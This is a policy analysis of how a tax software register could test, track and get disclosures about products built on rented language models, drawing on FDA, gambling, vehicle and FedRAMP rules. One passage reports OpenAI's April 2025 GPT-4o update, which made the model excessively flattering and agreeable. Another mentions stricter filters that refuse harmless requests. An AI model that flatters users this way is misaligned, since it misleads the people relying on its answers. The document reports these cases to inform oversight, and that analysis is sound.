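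Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements of benchmarking. Three concern safety: recognising emergencies, staying within the device's intended scope, and admitting uncertainty. A device can fail on scope by refusing too much as well as too little. Four test clinical skill, including asking the right follow-up questions and calculating doses. Two test whether performance holds up across patient groups and under small changes, such as repeated runs or a reworded question. The tenth applies only to devices that carry out tasks in several steps.

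Most of this would be excessive for a receipt sorter, but the test of small changes would suit Tallybrook well. The vendor could photograph a restaurant bill twice, once flat and once creased, and check whether it gets the same category both times.

For clinical confirmation, the FDA describes five methods, in rising order of rigour:

- running the device on past patients' data
- shadow deployment, in which clinicians do not see the device's output
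- conversations with actors who play patients
- review of real cases by clinicians
- a prospective study, which follows patients from the start

The FDA would not necessarily require a prospective study for every device. For tax software, the two cheapest methods would provide much of the evidence a register needs. Tallybrook's vendor could run its model on last year's receipts, which accountants have already sorted, or have a new model label this month's receipts in the background while the old one still serves customers.

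Manufacturers would fix the scope, scoring rules, expert graders and pass mark before testing, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), which would make it harder to lower the pass mark after a disappointing result. The FDA has not decided how large the tests should be, and asks how manufacturers should choose sample sizes. It also asks whether third parties could hold secret datasets, run some of the tests or provide expert graders, according to the law firm WSGR.

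Two of the FDA's other suggestions would improve almost any register's tests. WSGR notes that for some devices it may be right to test the clinician and the software together. The FDA also asks whether to compare a device with what would happen without it. A receipt model that is wrong 2 per cent of the time may reduce errors if business owners would otherwise get 5 per cent wrong themselves, but increase them if a bookkeeper would otherwise get 1 per cent wrong.

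The FDA is also open to letting a language model grade the answers, provided the grader is independent of both the manufacturer and the model developer. Innolitics welcomes this and suggests that experts label 1,000 reports so that a model can learn to judge the next 9,000. Innolitics sells help with building such tests, so it would gain from the change, but the method would still spare experts much of the labelling. Vals AI already uses GPT 5.4 to grade every answer on Tax Agent Bench.

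A grader cannot verify an error rate much lower than its own. If an automatic grader wrongly accepts or rejects 1 per cent of labels, it will misjudge about 30 of 2,995 receipts. The vendor could not use it to show an error rate of 0.1 per cent unless people checked the grader's work.

### What gambling regulators certify

Gambling regulators already certify software whose outputs are supposed to vary. An online casino uses a random number generator to pick the next card or where a reel stops, and players cannot tell whether it is fair. In Britain, an approved test house must examine a new generator before the casino may release it, and the casino sends the test house's report to the Gambling Commission. The Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* requires the test house to review the source code as well as the output. The report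 must give the generator's version and digital signature, which identifies the exact software.

The statistical part checks whether the numbers look random. The Indiana Administrative Code specifies the chi-squared test, which compares how often each result appears with how often it should, and requires software to pass at the 99 per cent level. If software simulates 60,000 rolls of a fair die, each face should come up about 10,000 times. The tester squares each difference from 10,000, divides it by 10,000 and adds up the six results. With 10,400 sixes and 9,920 of every other face, the total is 19.2. A fair die would exceed 15.1 only 1 per cent of the time, so the software fails, even though sixes came up less than one percentage point too often.

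Checking that each number comes up equally often is not enough, because a generator that counted from one to six over and over would pass. The *Software Random Number Generator* standard from Ontario's gambling regulator, the AGCO, also lists tests for suspicious streaks and for links between one number and later ones.

A test house can generate millions of numbers cheaply, and it knows from the rules of the game how often each should appear. The same knowledge helps after release, when the Gambling Commission expects operators to compare what a game pays out with the return it advertises. Tallybrook has no equivalent figure, because nobody knows the correct share of staff travel in next month's receipts until an accountant has looked at them. Statistical testing is still possible, but it is slower and more expensive.

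The rest of the method depends on having the program. GLI, a testing laboratory whose standards regulators can adopt, divides its analysis of a generator into source code review, statistical analysis and software verification (GLI, 2016). For verification, a computer calculates a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the file produces a different hash. GLI's standard for online gaming systems requires the system to be able to check at least once every 24 hours that its critical components are authentic copies of the approved ones (GLI, 2020). An independent party must also have a way to verify them.

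The comparison with Tallybrook shows where the method breaks down:

| Step | Random number generator | Tallybrook's rented model |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | The laboratory reads the supplier's source code | The vendor can show its own code and instructions, but not the model |
| Test the outputs | Millions of numbers, compared with known probabilities | Thousands of receipts, compared with accountants' labels |
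| Take a fingerprint | A hash of the approved program | A hash of the vendor's own files only |
| Check the live system | Compare the running program's hash with the approved one | Check that requests still name the same snapshot |

A vendor that downloaded an open model and ran it on its own servers could hash the model file, and the gambling method would work almost unchanged. The outputs might still vary slightly with server load, but a statistical test can allow for that.

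With a rented model, the snapshot's name replaces the fingerprint. The name is useful because it is much more specific than "a large language model" and the authority can compare it from one year to the next. But the model provider controls it, and neither the vendor nor a laboratory can calculate it from the model itself. GLI's *Certificate of Integrity* for one gambling company's generator limits its findings to the software and hardware that GLI examined. A laboratory could limit a certificate for Tallybrook in the same way, but it would have to rely on the model provider's word that customers were still using the model it had tested.

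## When must a vendor report a change, and who would notice if it did not?

HMRC does not require vendors to report a change of embedded model, and the Australian tax office asks only about changes that affect security. Regulators of medical devices, cars and government cloud services have more detailed rules for updates, and a register of tax software could borrow from all of them. But those rules depend on the regulated company knowing when its product has changed. A vendor that rents its model may not know, because the model provider can change the service without telling anyone. Regular tests on a fixed set of requests would reveal many of these changes, though small or occasional ones could still go undetected.

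### Four ways the answers can change

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists parts of a generative AI device that may change, including the model, the prompts (the instructions sent with each request), the guardrails and the user interface. For a register, who makes the change matters most, because that determines who knows about it.

| Change | Who knows, and when | Does the product's version number change? |
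|---|---|---|
| The model provider replaces the model behind a general name | The provider, in advance; the vendor, once it reads an announcement or notices different answers | No |
| The model provider retires a snapshot | Both, in advance, if the provider announces the date | Only if the vendor treats the switch as a new release |
| The model provider alters filters or serving software under the same name | The provider, though it may not realise that answers have changed | No |
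| The vendor alters its prompts, data sources or tools | The vendor, in advance | Only if the vendor treats the edit as a new release |

Suppose the register lists Tallybrook 8.2, which requests its model by a general name. The model provider can point that name at a new model. Tallybrook would then send the next receipt to the new model, even though the vendor has changed nothing and the product is still version 8.2.

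Requesting a dated snapshot prevents this only until the provider retires the snapshot. Tallybrook's requests would then fail, and the vendor would have to choose another model. It could make the change by editing one line in a settings file on its own server, without releasing a new version of the software.

Changes to filters and serving software are the hardest to see. A filter blocks certain requests or answers, and a stricter one might refuse a pharmacy receipt because it names a controlled drug. The serving software decides which computers handle a request and how they run the model. The snapshot's name can stay the same when either one changes. Hall Render notes that a rented model may influence refusals, content policies and the format of answers, while the device maker may have little access to information about the model.

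The vendor always knows about its own edits, but the authority may not. A new sentence in the prompt, such as "treat meals on business trips as staff travel", could move more receipts between categories than a new model would. A register that recorded only product versions could miss all four kinds of change. It would also need to record the snapshot's name and a version number for the vendor's instructions.

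### Evidence that hosted models change

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early evidence, compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, about the same as guessing. The share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code.

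Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The first version of the prime test had included only prime numbers. The March model usually answered "prime" and the June model usually answered "composite", so neither was working out the answer. The objection is right about ability, but a change in behaviour still matters to a vendor. If Tallybrook's model started to favour "staff travel" in unclear cases, customers' tax would change whether or not the model had become less capable. Even extra formatting could cause problems if Tallybrook's software expected only a category name.

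Both models in the 2023 comparison are long out of date, but more recent evidence comes from providers' own incident reports. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and users found that it had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the results of OpenAI's tests and a user trial had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

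*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults in the systems Anthropic uses to run its models. The first, which began on 5 August 2025, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It initially affected about 0.8 per cent of the model's requests, but 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the third could make the system discard the most probable next token. Customers were still requesting the same model by the same name. Anthropic's regular evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

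Changes to the software around a model can noticeably worsen a product. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), Anthropic traced the problem to three changes in the product: a lower default setting for how much the model reasons, a fault that discarded earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. The changes did not affect developers who used the model directly through the API. Anthropic took weeks to find all the causes, even though it was both the vendor and the model provider.

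These incidents show that a snapshot's name does not guarantee the same answers, and that a provider can misjudge the effect of its own update. They cannot be used to estimate how often hosted models change, because providers decide which problems to write about.

### Authorising changes in advance

The FDA's predetermined change control plans let device manufacturers make changes listed in the plan without a new submission. Covington dates the first plans to 2020, before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them in December 2022. Most AI devices still have no such plan. The FDA had made about 1,000 of its roughly 1,500 AI authorisations before it published final guidance on the plans in December 2024.

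The guidance divides a plan into three parts, which Tallybrook's vendor could adapt as follows:

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer sets out | Tallybrook's version |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes it intends to make | Move to a newer snapshot from the same model provider, with the same ten categories |
| Modification protocol | How it will manage data, retrain the model where relevant, test the result and release the update | Run both snapshots on the same receipts; switch only if the new one makes no more errors; start with 5 per cent of customers |
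| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | The new model may favour lower tax; accountants check the direction of every error |

The changes must stay within the device's intended use, so a plan for newer snapshots would not allow Tallybrook's vendor to have the model decide whether an expense is deductible. If a modified device fails the tests in the protocol, the manufacturer should not release it under the plan.

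That last condition is awkward for a vendor whose snapshot is about to be retired. For example, if the model provider announces on 1 March that it will retire Tallybrook's snapshot on 30 April, the vendor tests the replacement in March. If the replacement passes, the vendor switches, records the results and needs no further permission. If it fails, the vendor cannot keep the old model, whereas a manufacturer that owned its model could.

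A plan for a rented model therefore needs a fallback. Tallybrook could ask customers to categorize their receipts themselves until the vendor found a model that passed. This would be tedious for someone with 200 receipts, but the tax calculation would still work. A product that could not work without its model would need a second model, tested in advance.

The plan also depends on testing before release. This is possible when the model provider gives 60 days' notice that it is retiring a model, or when the vendor makes its own edits. The plan cannot authorise a change that the provider makes without notice, because customers would be using the altered model before the vendor had tested it.

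### Approving the update process

UN Regulation 156, which applies in the EU, Japan and elsewhere, takes a different approach to software in cars. The authority first assesses the manufacturer's software update management system, which is the set of procedures and records it uses to plan, check and deliver updates. A certificate for this system lasts up to three years. The manufacturer then needs approval for each vehicle type, and the regulation links that approval to the vehicle's software.

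An identification number called an RXSWIN links a vehicle's software to its approval. The X stands for the regulation, so a number for steering would identify the software relevant to the steering rules. Before an update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects any characteristic that the authority approved. If the update requires an extended or new approval, the manufacturer must also change the number. An inspector can read the number from the vehicle or, if the vehicle doesn't store it, compare the software versions with the manufacturer's declaration.

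A tax authority could copy this by approving the vendor's update procedure and giving the tax-relevant parts of the product their own number. Tallybrook's number might stand for version 12 of the instructions, a named snapshot and the list of ten categories. A redesigned menu would not change the number, but a new snapshot would at least require an assessment. When the old snapshot was retired on 30 April, the vendor would assess the replacement under its approved procedure and ask for a new approval only if the change affected something the authority had approved.

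This would suit frequent updates better than examining every version afresh. But the authority would rely heavily on the vendor's judgement, and a vendor with excellent paperwork could still choose a poor model.

The comparison with cars also has a technical limit. A carmaker receives its suppliers' software as files, and Regulation 156 requires it to keep data for confirming that they are the right ones, but Tallybrook's vendor has no file to check. A vehicle must also be able to return to its previous software or reach a safe state if an update fails. Tallybrook's vendor can restore its old instructions, but not a snapshot that the model provider has switched off.

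### Giving notice according to significance

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services for US government agencies. Cloud companies used to need permission for significant changes to a certified service, but FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced in February that they could give notice instead. The approval requirement had been one of the largest incentives to build separate versions for government customers. A register that required approval for every new model could have a similar effect, leaving listed products on older models than unlisted ones.

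The rules in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) set different duties for three types of change:

| Type of change | Notice required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | None | Normal fixes and small improvements |
| Adaptive | Within 10 business days after finishing | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal customer data to new services |
| Transformative | 30 and 10 business days before starting, then within 5 business days after finishing and again after verification | Adding an AI capability that affects federal customer data in a new way, for instance through a new outside service |

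A change that would alter the service's certification class needs a new assessment. In an emergency, a company can make any significant change first and send the notices afterwards. FedRAMP can also require a company under a corrective action plan to wait longer before making changes or to get approval in advance.

Each notice must explain why the company chose that category, what the change means for customers and who approved it. Companies must publish notices in both human-readable and machine-readable forms. They must also record how they classified potential changes and show these records to FedRAMP on request. Existing certificate holders must follow the rules from 1 January 2027, with a grace period that ends on 1 June for some of them.

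If Tallybrook came under these rules, a forced switch to another snapshot from the same model provider would most closely resemble FedRAMP's example of adding a model to an approved AI service. The vendor could switch in April and report it within 10 business days. A move to a different model provider might count as transformative, because customers' receipts would go to a new company. The vendor would then have to announce its initial plans 30 business days, or six weeks, before starting. With 60 days' notice of the retirement, it would have about 18 days to find a replacement and prepare that announcement in order to start the switch by the deadline.

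A tax authority could not copy FedRAMP's categories unchanged, because FedRAMP designed them around security. Its 2025 definition, taken from a federal standard, covers changes likely to affect "the security or privacy posture of a system". A new model snapshot that mislabelled twice as many restaurant bills might not count as a significant change under this definition, just as it might not under the Australian tax office's framework. The tax authority would need to widen the definition to cover effects on tax and pay.

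### Notice of every change, or only of large ones?

Requiring notice of every change is simple to state and leaves vendors no room to play down an update. But if each of HMRC's almost 3,000 vendors edited its prompts once a week, HMRC would receive about 156,000 notices a year. Spending ten minutes on each would take 26,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 16 people. Most notices would concern trivial edits, and officials would soon stop reading them closely.

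The authority could instead set a threshold based on effect, such as requiring notice when the error rate rises by more than one percentage point. But the vendor would first have to measure the rise, which can take thousands of labelled receipts. A vendor that did not test would have nothing to report, so the rule would burden careless vendors less than careful ones. OpenAI's experience in April 2025 also suggests that companies can misjudge which updates are subtle, even when they do test.

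A threshold based on plain facts would be easier to enforce. The vendor would report any change to the snapshot, the model provider, the task or the need for a person to confirm the result. An official could check most of these against a document or a screen, without estimating an error rate. Some vendors would no doubt design around these boundaries, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce feared device makers would. They might keep the same snapshot and make large changes through the prompt.

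FedRAMP's record-keeping rule is a partial solution. The vendor could log every edit to its prompts, data sources and tools, but notify the authority only when an edit crossed one of the factual thresholds. If complaints about restaurant bills began in March, the authority could ask for March's entries. This would add very little work for a careful vendor, since it needs such a log to find its own mistakes.

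The timing of notice should depend on the type of change. A new task, such as deciding whether an expense is deductible, could require notice before launch. A forced change of snapshot could require notice within ten days afterwards, with any test results the vendor had. Requiring advance notice in every case might leave customers without a working product just before a filing deadline.

### The FDA's question about model providers' updates

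A vendor cannot report a change it does not know about. The FDA asks in Question 24 of its August 2026 discussion paper how manufacturers can detect and respond to a model provider's updates. According to Covington, the FDA's examples are contracts and technical controls. The most obvious technical control is to request a dated snapshot of the model.

The paper leaves open what should happen next. According to Arnold & Porter, the options range from a note in the manufacturer's internal quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. A change control plan is one option between the two. Prior authorisation would be difficult when the model provider decides when the model changes, because the change might already have happened by the time the FDA decided whether to permit it.

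Lenz identifies a gap in the FDA's quality regulation, which requires new checks after release when a device's design changes. A generative device may drift even though its manufacturer has made no distinct change, so nothing triggers the checks. WSGR reports that the FDA suggests repeating the checks on a fixed schedule as well as after events such as a change to the underlying model. The schedule matters more for rented models, since it does not depend on anyone telling the manufacturer that the model has changed.

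Commenters gave the FDA competing advice, according to RAPS. In October 2024, before the FDA asked for advice, Innolitics published a proposal that manufacturers repeat a performance test every night to catch unexpected changes to a cloud company's model, and asked the FDA whether this would be sufficient. It also advises manufacturers to negotiate a fixed model version and notice of changes. Innolitics sells this kind of work, but its reasoning is sound, because a study done before launch measures one version of a model, perhaps months before the first customer uses the product.

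Manufacturers may resist a general duty of this kind. MedTech Dive reported that AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, argued in earlier comments to the FDA that existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for monitoring, and that it preferred risk-based requirements. This position is reasonable for a device whose software stays the same until the manufacturer updates it, but less convincing for a rented model, where Lenz's gap means that the existing rules may never apply.

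### How to detect a change from outside

A model may answer the same request differently at different times, so one changed label in a nightly test is little evidence that the model has changed. The vendor can instead send a fixed set of requests many times, record how often each answer appears, and later compare those rates with a new batch.

Take one borderline restaurant bill. In January the model labels it "staff travel" 70 per cent of the time and "client entertainment" 30 per cent. In March the shares are 50 and 50. A simple measure of the difference squares the change in each share and adds the results:

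(0.7 − 0.5)² + (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.08

The measure is zero if the shares are the same. The vendor has only a sample of answers, so some difference will appear by chance. To allow for this, it can pool the January and March answers and divide them at random into two groups, thousands of times. If fewer than 5 per cent of these random divisions produce a difference at least as large as the one between January and March, the vendor concludes that the model has probably changed.

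*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a more general version of this test, which compares whole passages of text. The researchers first tried it on models they had deliberately altered, for instance by compressing or retraining them. The test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent across the alterations, using an average of ten answers per prompt. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's openly available Llama models. The answers from 11 of these services differed detectably from those of the models Meta had released.

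Those researchers could run Meta's original models themselves and use the results as a reference. Tallybrook's vendor can only compare a closed model's answers with its earlier ones. The vendor could discover that the model had changed since January, but not whether it had been the advertised model in January.

Some APIs also report the probability the model gave to each possible token, which allows a more sensitive test. A shift from 70 to 69 per cent is then visible directly, without hundreds of repeated requests. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin and colleagues requested one token at a time and could detect a single additional step of training. They put the cost at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. However, some model providers do not report these probabilities, and those that do could stop doing so.

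Occasional faults are harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on text work poorly when a provider sends only some requests to a substitute model. Early in Anthropic's routing fault, for example, 0.8 per cent of requests went to the wrong servers. A nightly run of 300 receipts would have included about two affected requests, and both might have received the right label anyway. In the worst hour, the same test would have included about 48.

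Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A nightly test that is wrong 5 per cent of the time when nothing has changed would raise about 18 false alarms a year. A stricter limit of 0.1 per cent would reduce this to about one every three years, but the test would miss more small changes. The vendor could keep the looser limit and repeat the test before acting, since a lasting change should show up again the next night.

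A positive result shows only that the answers are different, and the new model may be better. To check, the vendor needs receipts with known correct labels. That test takes more work than the nightly comparison, so the comparison is most useful for deciding when to run it. A register could require both steps, and a notice if the labelled test confirmed that errors had become more common.

### If the vendor stays silent

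A vendor that detects a change may still prefer not to report it. Customers are unlikely to report a change that lowers their tax. The model provider knows which snapshots it serves, but it has no duty to the register and may not know what Tallybrook uses them for.

Where model providers publish the dates they retire snapshots, an authority could catch some unreported changes by comparing those dates with the snapshots named in its register. If Tallybrook's entry still named the retired snapshot in June, the vendor must have switched models, or stopped using one, without updating its entry. A short program could run this check on every listed product each night.

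The comparison would not reveal an altered prompt or filter. To detect those changes, the authority could open an ordinary customer account with Tallybrook and submit the same photographed receipts every month. Because this tests the finished product, it could pick up any of the four kinds of change, including the vendor's own edits. The test would not identify the cause, but the authority could then ask to see the vendor's log. Testing thousands of products this way would be expensive, so it would make sense to start with the few used to file the most returns.

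## What can a vendor disclose when the model belongs to another company?

A vendor that rents its model can state which model it requests, what the model does in the product and how the product performed in the vendor's own tests. It can also repeat what the model provider publishes, but usually cannot verify those claims. With a closed model, the vendor never sees the model itself or its full training data, so an authority that wants to know about them has to go to the model provider. EU law already requires model providers to give some information to companies that build on their models, but those companies do not have to pass it on to a tax authority.

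### What Tallybrook's vendor knows

| Information | Where the vendor gets it | What it is worth to the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider and name of the model requested | Its own code and invoices | Officials can check it against the vendor's logs |
| Tasks, instructions, tools and settings | Its own files | Officials can inspect them |
| Error rate on customers' receipts | Its own tests | As good as the test |
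| Release date, retirement date, accepted inputs | The model provider's documentation | Anyone can look it up |
| General test scores, known weaknesses, summary of training data | The model provider's published reports | The vendor can repeat it but not vouch for it |
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and full training data | Not available for a closed model | None |
| Changes to filters under the same model name | Only the model provider's announcements, if any | Silence proves nothing |

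Even the first row depends partly on the model provider. The vendor knows which snapshot it requested. It can also log the model name that normally comes back with the reply, but it relies on the provider for that name. A register should therefore record which model the product requests, which the vendor can honestly declare.

Some vendors know less because they don't rent the model themselves. Tallybrook's vendor, for example, might buy receipt reading as a ready-made service from a specialist company that rents a model from someone else. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that in chains like this the company at the end may be unable to identify all its suppliers, and a supplier may not know that its model has ended up in a sensitive product.

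A register should let vendors answer that their supplier will not tell them. HTI-1, the repealed US rule for health records, did not allow this answer for training data, which gave vendors a reason to write something vague. Admitting that the information is missing is more useful, because if 200 vendors report that the same model provider withheld the same information, the authority knows whom to ask.

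A vendor that downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers has the weights. It can keep using the same model for as long as it likes, but it may know little about the training data.

The published documents that a vendor can repeat have not improved. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how much model developers disclose, gave an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may come from new criteria and from companies scored for the first time, such as Alibaba and xAI. Companies disclosed least about their training data and computing power, and about how people use their models after release. They published test results more readily, but often without enough detail to reproduce them or to tell whether the test questions had been in the training data. A bill introduced in the US Congress in March 2026, H.R. 8094,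 would require developers of certain large models to publish information on training, limitations and evaluation, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise about their models

Retirement dates are the most useful information a vendor can copy from its model provider, because an authority can use them to see when a listed product will have to change. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest model providers, publish their retirement policies and a list of dates, OpenAI on its developer site and Anthropic in *Model deprecations*.

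| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | Six months for generally available models; three for specialised variants; perhaps two weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models |
| Who gets an email | Customers actively using the model | Customers using the model on Anthropic's own API |
| Recent notices | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027 | Claude Opus 4.5: 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 |

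OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. It gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and its list of retirements gives no reason for the shorter period. A developer on OpenAI's community forum objected that the shutdown came "without required notice". Anthropic has kept to the 60 days it now promises, but in August 2025 its *Model Deprecations* page offered at least six months, subject to a footnote. A vendor that relied on such a page when choosing its model has little protection if the page changes.

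A tax authority might care about the January dates because the deadline for filing UK Self Assessment returns online is 31 January. A British product that still uses GPT-4o will lose it 17 days before the deadline, and one that uses Claude Opus 4.5 will lose it nine days before. Both would have had time to switch, but they would be running a replacement model, perhaps with light testing, in the busiest fortnight of the year.

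These policies cover only retirement and do not promise notice of a new filter or of a change to the software that runs a model if the model's name stays the same. Besides retirements, Anthropic's list records one change to its API, whose version dated 21 October 2026 no longer accepts temperature, the setting for randomness. A vendor that had told a register "we set the randomness to zero" would have to withdraw the statement when it moved to that version.

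The register would also have to define its terms, because the industry uses them loosely. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI replaced the model behind the general name "chat-latest" and described this as updating a "snapshot". Anthropic's older models have dates in their names, but newer ones, such as claude-opus-5-5, do not. An official cannot tell from a name whether it will always refer to the same model. The form should require the vendor to state whether the model provider can put a different model behind the name.

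A model's retirement date also depends on which company hosts it for the vendor. Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's services offer Claude models on their own schedules, and Microsoft's *Model retirements* list has separate dates for the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* announced that Claude Opus 4 would become unavailable on Snowflake's data platform on 1 May, 45 days before Anthropic retired it. A register that recorded the model but not the host could list the wrong date.

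### Ways of reaching the model provider

Authorities can get information that a vendor lacks by requiring the vendor to ask for it or by asking the model provider directly.

| Route | Who tells whom | Compulsory? | If the model provider refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The model provider tells the vendor what the contract specifies | Only once both have signed | The vendor accepts standard terms or finds another model |
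| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model provider documents the model for companies that build on it | Yes | The vendor can complain to the European Commission, which can impose fines |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers give the system's maker what it needs to comply | From December 2027 or August 2028 | The maker may have to change supplier |
| FDA master file | The model provider sends the FDA confidential information | No, and still only an idea | The device maker relies on its own evidence |
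| Chinese filing and registration | The model provider files the model; companies that call it register their applications | Yes, for the public services it covers | The service cannot lawfully launch |
| US insurance proposal | Suppliers of models would register with state regulators | Not yet in force | Not settled |
| FedRAMP certification | The cloud company gives FedRAMP evidence of security | Only for companies that want federal customers | It loses those customers |
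| EU financial oversight | Financial firms report their suppliers; overseers question the critical ones | Yes | Daily penalty payments |

### Contract terms passed up the chain

The simplest approach is for the authority to impose conditions on the vendor and leave the vendor to obtain what it needs from the model provider by contract. Hall Render advises makers of medical devices to review their contracts with model providers for transparency, fixed versions, audit rights, notice of updates, incident response and contingency plans. Tallybrook's vendor would want all of these. Lawyers have drafted suitable wording, such as the template clauses in SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), which include a section on general-purpose AI.

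A small vendor has little bargaining power with a large model provider. Suppose Tallybrook has 50,000 customers with 200 receipts a year each, and sorting a receipt uses 500 tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the five billion tokens it uses each year would cost $5,000. No large model provider will negotiate audit rights for that amount. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have sold access to their models on standard terms that disclaim any promise of accurate outputs, and a customer of this size has to accept those terms or go elsewhere.

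A register could change this a little by setting the same requirement for every vendor. If HMRC required its almost 3,000 vendors to have a contract clause giving them notice of model updates, a model provider could offer all of them one standard clause, which is much cheaper than negotiating with each. The provider's decision would depend on how much business those vendors bring. If it refused, the vendors would have to change models or lose their listing, while the provider would lose a few thousand dollars from each.

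A contract also gives the information to the vendor, not the authority. If the model provider marks it as confidential, Tallybrook's vendor may not be free to repeat it in a public register. An authority relying on contracts would need to require that they allow the vendor to show the information to officials.

### The EU AI Act's two duties

The AI Act creates two separate duties for model providers, and only the first would help Tallybrook.

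Under Article 53, a company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must prepare documentation for companies that build the model into their own systems, and keep it up to date. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Most free and open-source models are exempt. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* says the documentation must give the companies that receive it a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. The minimum contents, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*, include a general description of the model and the type and origin of its training data.

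If Tallybrook were sold in the EU, its vendor could use this documentation to fill in several entries it would otherwise have to leave blank. The vendor would learn roughly where the training data came from, but would not get the data itself. It would learn nothing about restaurant bills, because the documentation describes the model and not each customer's use of it. The Act does not require the vendor to send any of this to a tax authority, so whoever runs a register would have to ask for it.

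Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duty. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its capacity is limited, with 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

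A vendor that does not receive its documentation from the model provider can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). It must give its name and explain why it qualifies, and the Commission treats the complaint as confidential. Tallybrook's vendor might still hesitate, because the provider could probably guess who had complained and the product depends on the provider's service. A tax authority that saw the same gap in 200 register entries would be better placed to raise it with the Commission.

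The second duty, in Article 25, is stronger but applies only to high-risk systems. The maker of such a system and its suppliers must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will provide so that the maker can comply with the Act. A July 2026 amendment added AI models by name to the list of supplies covered (European Commission's *Article 25*). The amending law entered into force on 27 July (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It also postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*).

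The Act does not treat sorting receipts as a high-risk use, but it does treat recommending which employees to promote as one. If Tallybrook's payroll side began to make such recommendations, its vendor could expect a written agreement with the model provider. The model provider might respond by forbidding that use in its terms.

Schnurr thinks suppliers should have that option, provided they do not also market the model for high-risk work or knowingly accept such use. He also argues that each company in the supply chain should pass information to the next under existing contracts, and that suppliers should be free to decline requests for information the maker does not need for compliance. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which his paper appeared, and these limits would suit large suppliers. The practical reasoning is still good, because a maker cannot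 sign an agreement with a supplier it has never heard of. But if one company in the chain does not cooperate, the information does not reach any company after it.

Schnurr suggests that companies send the most sensitive material, such as how they obtained their training data, to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the maker. Article 25 does not currently provide for this, because the duty it describes is owed to the maker. The FDA's discussion paper includes a similar idea.

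### The FDA's master file for foundation models

A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares the master file, which model providers would submit to the FDA in confidence, to an arrangement for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to share its recipe with the drug companies that buy them, but the FDA needs the recipe to assess the drug. The FDA already accepts master files on matters such as materials, packaging and sterilisation.

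For a foundation model, the file might describe the model's design, where its training data came from, its known failures, its results on health-related tests and for different groups of patients, and its safeguards. Innolitics notes that the FDA's list also includes commitments to give notice of updates. The model provider would decide which device makers could refer to the file, and those makers would not need to see it. WSGR sees efficiency as the main benefit, since FDA reviewers could rely on one consistent set of facts about a model, including facts that the device makers may not have.

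Accepting a file would not mean approving the model, so each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

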